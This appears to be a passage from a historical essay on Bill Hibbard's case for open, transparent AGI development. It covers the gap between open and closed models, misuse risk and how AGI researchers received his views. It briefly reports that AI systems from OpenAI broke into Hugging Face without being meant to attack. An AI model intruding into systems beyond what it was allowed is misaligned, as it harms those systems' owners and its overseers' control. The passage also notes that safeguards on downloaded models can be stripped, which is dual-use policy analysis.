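Open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones, and estimates vary with the method and the subject. In its 2026 tests of hacking ability, AISI found that open models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months in 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap in hacking ability at six to seven months in October 2026. On Epoch AI's index of general capability, open models had averaged about four months behind since January 2026, compared with an earlier estimate of around three.

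These figures may overstate the open models' abilities. CAISI, the US government's counterpart to AISI, judged that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but still significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) also argues that closed models tend to be more robust and useful than open ones with similar scores.

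Even so, the gap is about as long as the six months of safety work in Bostrom's example. If a leading developer paused for that long, anyone might then be able to download a model nearly as good as its own. AISI describes the gap as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can repair their systems before similar abilities become available without safeguards.

Hibbard's argument from scarce computers also does not apply to open weights. Few people can afford to train a model from a design, but anyone who downloads the weights gets a model whose training the developer has already paid for. AISI tested models on a simulated attack on a company network, which it estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. A full run cost about $85 with the closed models used for comparison, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. None of these runs faced active defenders,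 and DeepSeek's model got less far than the others.

Dr. Amoral could therefore use someone else's AI without a conspicuous data centre, although he would still need such a data centre to train a better AI. AISI points out that people can remove a downloaded model's safeguards and run the model on unmonitored private systems, and that the developer can never withdraw it. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that governments can still use export controls after developers have lost control of the weights, but only at the right chokepoints.

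### Attack and defence so far

An incident in 2026 reversed what Hibbard had expected. AI systems from OpenAI, a closed company, broke into Hugging Face, although OpenAI had not meant to attack anybody. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that a system that stops one attack can help to stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI called this overstated, because a hospital cannot change its tactics in a week as a criminal gang can.

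Both were right, but about different defenders. Hugging Face is an AI company with skilled engineers and could use a new model immediately. Hospitals, water companies and small firms depend on updates that other people write, and they may be slow to install them. Hibbard's first reply and Cascio's case for shared knowledge hold for these defenders only if help reaches them in time.

Open source developers often publish a repair before users receive it, and the repair shows attackers where the weakness is. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn published repairs to the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. The delay was less dangerous when only skilled people could do this. Firefox's developers can reduce the danger while keeping their code open by shortening the time between publishing a repair and delivering it.

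Most evidence on deliberate mass harm concerns what might happen. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026) reports that AI developers and government institutes now treat a major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical attack as a credible concern. Its title implies that no such attack had yet occurred. Goertzel and Pitt's observation that terrorists make little use of advanced technology has therefore held so far, but the AI models that might make up for terrorists' lack of skill are new.

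Nobody can recall a published model, so the best time to look for dangers is before release. OpenAI tried this in 2025 with gpt-oss, its open-weight model. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how researchers trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, to find out what a malicious user might achieve. Even with this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, one of OpenAI's closed models. Such a test fits Hibbard's aims better than publishing everything at once, because the developer can withhold a model that is too dangerous and outsiders can examine one that is released. But it relies on the developer to run the test and to act on a bad result. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the White House's voluntary reviews for hacking risk covered certain closed models but apparently not open ones.

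## How AGI researchers received the arguments

Most of the people who argued with Hibbard and Goertzel about misuse, such as Alexander and Bostrom, did not build AGI systems. The researchers who met in Memphis left far less on record about their views. None of them seems to have published a reply to *Open Source AI*, although Yudkowsky had published one to Hibbard's rule about machine motives in 2003. The evidence is mostly indirect and comes from conference programmes, one small survey and a few exchanges with Hibbard.

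### Technical papers and political ones

dblp, a bibliography of computer science, lists *Open Source AI* on pages 473 to 477 of the Memphis proceedings, among the workshop papers. This was no snub. Goertzel was one of the volume's editors, and his own papers on OpenCog and on the ethical development of AGI are in the same group.

The arrangement shows what the organisers counted as AGI research. Work on ethics could get into the main programme of AGI-08 if it included a design. Ronald Arkin spoke in the session on architectures about building ethical limits into robots that use lethal force. Hibbard's paper on sequence prediction was also in the main programme, but he had to discuss who should control intelligent machines at the later workshop, which drew roughly half as many people.

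Hibbard's list of his writings shows the same division over a longer period. From 2008 to 2014 he had seven technical papers at AGI conferences. On politics, he gave the 2008 workshop talk, "AI Politics", and spoke for less than six minutes of a ten-minute slot at a 2011 workshop. He also had a submission rejected in 2009. The list is weak evidence of prejudice against politics, because he may have submitted more technical work.

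### Two rejections

The 2009 workshop turned down Hibbard's one-page paper *Temptation* (2009), which argued that AI is more likely to give a small group power over everyone else than to fight humanity, as people usually imagine. Google's leaders seemed decent to him, but they would know what hundreds of millions of people searched for, and might be tempted to use this for political marketing or social manipulation. An army of robot soldiers might tempt a country's leaders to seize the government. He thought the greatest temptation would be for rich and powerful people to put their own minds into the largest artificial brains and dominate society for millions of years. He ended by asking Hollywood to make films about this, and offered plots from his own stories.

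The organisers did include social questions. According to the announcement, AGI-09's *The Future of AI* (2009), James Albus would ask how people would get an income if AGI did all the jobs, which had been one of Hibbard's main concerns for years. Goertzel would discuss whether the best path to ethical AGI was "sousveillance", in which ordinary people watch the powerful as well as being watched by them. This idea is close to Hibbard's transparency. However, the call for papers included the question of whether robots might seize power, though not whether their owners might.

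Hibbard's list gives no reason for the rejection. The paper's quality could explain it. He described the temptations but gave little evidence that anyone would yield to them, and a reviewer might not have known how to assess the appeal to Hollywood. The rejection therefore shows little about what AGI researchers thought of the argument.

In 2005 Hibbard submitted *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* to a symposium on machine ethics run by AAAI, the main professional society for AI. The organisers rejected the paper but offered him a poster. A reviewer had objected to his claim of a long-term trend towards equality, partly because he also described people as self-interested. Hibbard replied that in Hobbes, self-interested people make a social contract because they need cooperation.

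In *Rebuttal to Reviews for 2005 AAAI Symposium on Machine Ethics*, Hibbard complained that the symposium had no serious discussion of practical problems such as nearly total unemployment. He knew of another rejected paper, by a well-known writer on AI ethics, that had dealt with them. Selmer Bringsjord's accepted paper raised the dangers that Bill Joy had described, but only to rebut Joy. Hibbard was not a neutral judge, since the reviewers had just rejected his paper, and someone had read the political argument and disagreed with one of its premises. But the symposium belonged to mainstream AI, so the objection is not evidence of what AGI researchers thought.

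### The AGI-09 survey

Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel ran the only survey that came close to addressing how researchers received the arguments, questioning 21 participants at the 2009 conference. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel 2010), a magazine article, gave the highlights, and *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel 2011) gave the full results. Eleven participants were academics, including six PhD students. Most of the rest worked for companies or independent research groups, and one was a patent attorney. All but four of the 21 were doing AI research.

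Respondents imagined that someone had built the first AGI able to pass the Turing test, meaning it could converse well enough to be mistaken for a human. They then estimated the probability of a negative outcome for humanity with each of three possible builders: an open source project, the US military, and a private company focused on profit.

Four people put the probability above 60% in every case. Only four gave the same figure for all three builders, so the other seventeen thought it mattered who built the machine, though they disagreed about how. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, a later summary, reproduces a chart of every respondent's three estimates and reports the paper's conclusion that the experts lacked consensus. Neither AI Impacts nor the magazine article gives an average for each builder or the number of people who thought the open source project safest. Goertzel ran an open source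 project and would have had good reason to advertise a clear preference for one among the respondents. He and his co-authors mentioned no such preference in the highlights, which suggests that there was none, but this is only an argument from silence.

Even a clear ranking would have been weak evidence of what AGI researchers in general thought. Four out of 21 is 19%, but with a random sample of that size, the true share among AGI researchers could have been anywhere from about 5% to 42%. The sample was also not random, and AI Impacts points out that people who attend such a conference are probably unusually optimistic about how soon human-level AI will arrive.

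The question was also about builders, not transparency. An army differs from an open source project in purpose, budget and discipline as well as secrecy. Someone who gave the military the worst figure might have been thinking of weapons, and would then have given the same figure to an army that published all its code. To test Hibbard's claim, the researchers would have had to describe two similar companies, only one of which published its designs.

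Other answers bear more directly on Hibbard's politics. Several respondents worried mainly about the AGI itself, and others mainly about the people who would control it, so AGI researchers were divided on the same question as Yudkowsky and Hibbard. One predicted that within thirty years computers would do the work of doctors, lawyers and programmers for pennies an hour, and that AGI would probably eliminate almost all decently paid jobs. Another hoped that everyone would get an early and pleasant retirement, an idea similar to Hibbard's proposal to lower the pension age to birth.

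AGI researchers had less sympathy for the way he wanted governments to take charge. The stricter of his two schemes from 2003 would have put all powerful AI into a government project modelled on the Manhattan Project. Most respondents expected little benefit from funding of $100 billion a year, and several preferred modest grants to many groups over a crash programme with a single approach. One thought that massive funding makes a field more corrupt and more hostile to dissent. Their answers were about progress rather than safety, but a government monopoly would have the same faults whatever its purpose.

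### Agreement, and a change of subject

Three years later Luke Muehlhauser, the head of the Singularity Institute, seriously considered Hibbard's political argument. *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (Muehlhauser and Hibbard, 2012) contains fourteen messages they exchanged between April and July. Muehlhauser began with six statements that both men accepted, including that AGI was likely this century and that people would have to take care to make it turn out well. The draft of these statements called AGI a potential existential risk, and Hibbard had asked for it to mention "other serious risks" too.

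The other risks were political. Hibbard worried more about a machine that perfectly learned the values of its rich and powerful masters and dominated everyone else on their behalf than about one that failed to learn human values. He thought this problem was harder than the technical one and compared it to financial crises. People largely know how to prevent these crises, by limiting debt and banning accounting that hides it, but cannot get the rules adopted.

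Hibbard also argued that the institute's own goals required politics. Muehlhauser wanted research on AI safety to speed up and research on AI capabilities to slow down. Hibbard said that doing this worldwide would take an intense political effort, and that even if someone discovered how to build a safe machine, someone would still have to make everyone else build theirs that way. He thought slowing AI down was impossible because companies, armies and medical researchers all wanted it too much.

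Muehlhauser accepted nearly all of this. He called the political problem "Very Hard" and was not sure whether the technical one was harder. But he had only two political proposals. One was to have governments treat superintelligence as a weapon of mass destruction, which he admitted might start an arms race. The other was to persuade a few leading AGI researchers to quit, as the physicist Joseph Rotblat had quit the Manhattan Project for reasons of conscience. This is a local strategy in Yudkowsky's sense, since it needs only a handful of people to cooperate, but Rotblat's example is discouraging because the project finished the bomb without him.

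Hibbard asked how to create a political movement for AI that benefits everyone. Muehlhauser doubted that a better-informed public would make wise decisions about something so complicated, and thought the historical record was evidence against it. He added that experts might think just as poorly. If so, the public's lack of wisdom is no reason to leave the decision to experts, who may also have interests of their own. Hibbard answered with examples of movements that had achieved something, including the civil rights and arms control movements. He suggested that a new one could start from existing worries about privacy and automation.

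He also wanted more AI experts to speak about the political danger. In his view, those who reassured the public had considered only whether a machine might escape all human control, not whether it might let a small group dominate everyone else. He admitted that his own letters and articles had not reached the wider culture very effectively.

After the first four messages, the two men said little about politics. Most of the other ten are about whether anyone can specify human values precisely enough for a machine. Muehlhauser repeated Yudkowsky's point that a machine able to learn human values need not be motivated to serve them. Hibbard argued that nearly everybody regards human extinction as about the worst possible outcome, so a machine that combined people's preferences in any reasonable way would avoid it. His argument assumes that builders can make a machine follow people's preferences,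 which was the difficulty Muehlhauser had raised. Hibbard acknowledged that he had no proof of a solution.

Muehlhauser agreed with much of Hibbard's political argument, then went back to the problem his institute worked on. Hibbard, who had asked him to explain the technical difficulties, went along. The dialogue is good evidence of Muehlhauser's response to Hibbard's politics, but it provides no evidence about the reception of openness because neither man mentioned open source or transparency.

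A few readers commented on the political danger. One thought that a machine built for an exclusive club would not be so bad. The reader calculated that a machine devoting only 0.001% of its resources to what the rest of humanity cared about would be 100,000 times worse than one that served everybody, but considered this negligible beside the difference between a friendly machine and an unfriendly one. The calculation measures a good future by its resources, of which the universe has plenty. It leaves out whether people outside the club would have any rights or any say, and it depends on the club leaving them something. Another reader worried more about a "1% machine", which would serve the most powerful 1% of humanity, because it seemed a lot more likely than an accident that destroyed civilisation.

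### A prize for the technical half

In December 2012 the Singularity Institute awarded Hibbard its Turing Prize for the best AGI safety paper at that year's conference in Oxford, and he became one of its research associates. According to *Bill Hibbard Awarded Turing Prize* (Hobson, 2012), the institute gave the prize for work that increases awareness of the problem of AGI safety and makes technical progress on it. In the winning paper, "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors", Hibbard (2012) uses a mathematical model of an agent that interacts with its environment in a series of steps, and looks for designs that avoid behavior their makers did not intend.

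His solution has two stages. The first machine observes the world without acting on it until it has a model that includes what each person values. A second machine then acts to produce futures that the modelled people would rate highly, and it keeps relearning the model. Each person's rating lies between 0 and 1, and the machine applies a function that rises more slowly at higher ratings, so the same improvement counts for more when the person is dissatisfied. If the function were a square root, for example, raising a miserable person's rating from 0.04 to 0.09 would add 0.1 to the machine's score, while raising a contented person's from 0.81 to 0.86 would add less than 0.03.

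This is the political aim of his 2005 paper in mathematical form, since the machine takes everybody into account and favours the worst off. But an owner could still choose to build a machine that models only the owner's wishes. Hibbard had told Muehlhauser earlier that year that getting owners to build the right kind of machine was the harder problem. The prize shows that the institute respected Hibbard, a long-standing critic, but the institute gave it for the part of his work closest to its own.

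The prize did not bring the paper lasting attention either. In *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"*, Hibbard (2019) wrote that it had "since been largely forgotten", though he took some comfort from a new book by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that proposed similar principles. If AGI researchers could forget a prizewinning technical paper within seven years, they may have neglected a five-page workshop paper for reasons other than its politics.

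### Regulation and openness in a survey of the field

Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) reviewed a wide range of proposals for dealing with dangerous AGI in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*. The review cites eight works by Hibbard, including four from 2012, at least three of which are technical. It gives *Open Source AI* only one sentence. After describing Goertzel and Pitt's preference for open source development instead of regulation, it states that Hibbard also suggested developing AGI by open source methods, but not as an alternative to regulation. This distinction is accurate, but the review does not discuss any of Hibbard's reasons for openness.

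It gives Hibbard's case for regulation about as much space, and says that he "does not go into much detail". That is a fair description of the 2005 paper it cites. His most developed proposal, which included a computing threshold and certified chips, was in emails from 2003 that are not among the eight works. He had sent them to a mailing list, where later scholars were unlikely to look.

Sotala and Yampolskiy nevertheless rated regulation above openness. They listed regulation among the most promising proposals for the medium term, but did not list openness for either the medium or the long term. One reason is probably that they concentrated on machines that do harm even though their owners mean well, although they noted that AGI might also give its owners overwhelming power. When owners mean well, transparency is not needed to check their selfishness, and the only remaining argument for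 it is that it helps people find errors.

They also described proposals that would combine regulation with less openness. Grant Wilson's plan, which they considered possibly the most detailed, was for a treaty under which experts could have dangerous research restricted or temporarily banned. It also included oversight of scientific publications. A regulator who believes a design is dangerous may well want to stop people from publishing it, so regulation and openness may conflict, although Hibbard thought of them as allies.

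Sotala and Yampolskiy did not expect governments to regulate AGI soon, because most academics did not consider it a serious threat. Both worked on AGI safety rather than on building AGI, so their review is better evidence of what safety researchers thought of the proposals than of what the Memphis audience thought.

### The petition of 2016

In March 2016 Hibbard tried to start the movement he had been calling for. He and Goertzel conceived a petition with Nick Baladis, a student at MIT, and colleagues of Goertzel's at the Ethiopian firm iCog Labs put it online. *Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, the accompanying article by Goertzel, Hibbard and colleagues, repeated the arguments about hidden persuasion and the search for errors and added new ones. It argued that companies bring proprietary technology to poor countries only when they see enough profit in it, whereas local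 people can adapt open technology immediately. It noted that they were already adapting closed technology by pirating software and copying devices. It also suggested that openness might calm the fear of AI that comes from not knowing what it is.

The petition in *Transparent AI*, by Hibbard, Baladis and colleagues, asked people to agree that transparent, open development was the best option for humanity, but it did not ask for any law. The article mentioned that an informed public could take "individual or political action" and expressed hope for treaties on military AI, but someone who opposed all regulation could have signed the petition in good conscience. This may have been a compromise needed for a joint petition, since Goertzel distrusted government controls.

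Hibbard (2016) explained to a correspondent on the petition's mailing list that the aim of transparency was to let an informed public decide what restrictions to impose. Speaking only for himself, he speculated that officials might monitor or inspect AI projects according to how much computing power they used, just as they already treated weapons and banks differently depending on their scale. He described his political instincts as somewhat libertarian but had come to believe that a fully libertarian approach to AI would be a disaster.

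On 15 March, Hibbard (2016) asked supporters to spread the news in *Getting the word out about the petition*. Victoria Krakovna, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, replied the same day. She said that transparency about how AI works and what people use it for was very important, but that open-sourcing advanced AI would be dangerous. She was especially worried about "buggy code that could do harm in the hands of laypeople" and about code that lacked safeguards against bad actors. She thought the petition should not have combined the two demands.

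Krakovna accepted Hibbard's case for transparency but rejected the step from transparency to open source, which is also the weakest step in the 2008 paper. Hibbard responded the next day with his essay against Alexander, in which he argued that governments could find and stop dangerous secret projects. This does not answer her point about buggy code, which could do harm even if the people running it were hiding nothing.

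*Transparent AGI* reports a further objection from many commenters, who thought big companies would inevitably dominate AGI because they could buy any small group that made an important advance. Goertzel answered that some people cannot be bought, either because they are already rich, like the founders of OpenAI, or because they are "crazy / idealistic", like those behind OpenCog. He thought that if enough of them made progress, an open movement might outrun the companies, as Linux had in some respects. The founders of OpenAI turned out to be a poor example because, although nobody had to buy them out, their company needed far more money than they could give it, raised that money from investors, and kept its best models closed.

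The petition's page no longer displays the signatures, and the exchange with Krakovna was only three messages long. Neither suggests a mass movement, though few replies on a mailing list are weak evidence of what people thought. The critics who did write argued mostly against open source, not against telling the public what AI is for.

### Openness without social control

In January 2017, a larger part of the AI world agreed on 23 principles at a conference held by the Future of Life Institute at Asilomar in California. In *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, Hibbard (2017) refused to sign them. Two of the principles covered transparency, but only about why an AI system had caused harm and about its part in judicial decisions. Under others, AI should respect human values and everyone should share in the prosperity it creates. Hibbard pointed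 out that people disagree about values, and that sharing the prosperity could mean subsistence payments for people who lost their jobs and enormous wealth for AI's owners. If the public could not see what the owners were doing, it would have to trust them to interpret the principles fairly.

He had attended the institute's previous conference, in Puerto Rico in 2015, but wrote that the organisers had not invited him, Goertzel or the robot maker David Hanson to this one. The lack of an invitation is weak evidence about why the principles took the form they did. But at least one of the institute's founders knew of the petition and had already given her reasons for opposing half of it, so ignorance of the petition does not fully explain the omission.

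AGI researchers were friendlier to open source. Goertzel keeps a web page on the subject, where he recommends Hibbard's 2008 paper and names several open source AGI projects besides OpenCog, including OpenNARS, MicroPsi and AERA. This is evidence that researchers took up openness, but not that Hibbard persuaded them. Goertzel had announced OpenCog a month before Hibbard spoke in Memphis. A small project with little money also has good reasons to share its code, whatever its members think about democracy, because it needs volunteers.

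Those who accepted one half of Hibbard's position often did not adopt the other. Hibbard wanted progress to be slow enough for governments to keep up, whereas Goertzel, in a debate with the podcaster Liron Shapira, argued for "decentralized acceleration" (Shapira, in *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*). Sotala and Yampolskiy favoured regulation but said little about openness, and Krakovna wanted transparency without open source.

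Papers at the AGI conferences of 2025 and 2026 continued to address openness. Goertzel presented the new version of OpenCog, and Hatta worked out what the developers of an open AGI would have to publish. These papers show that the subject had moved from the workshop into research on how to build and check a system, though they are too few to show what most participants believe. Hibbard found encouragement outside the conferences, noting in his list of writings in June 2025 that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was advocating AI transparency. California passed its disclosure law that September.
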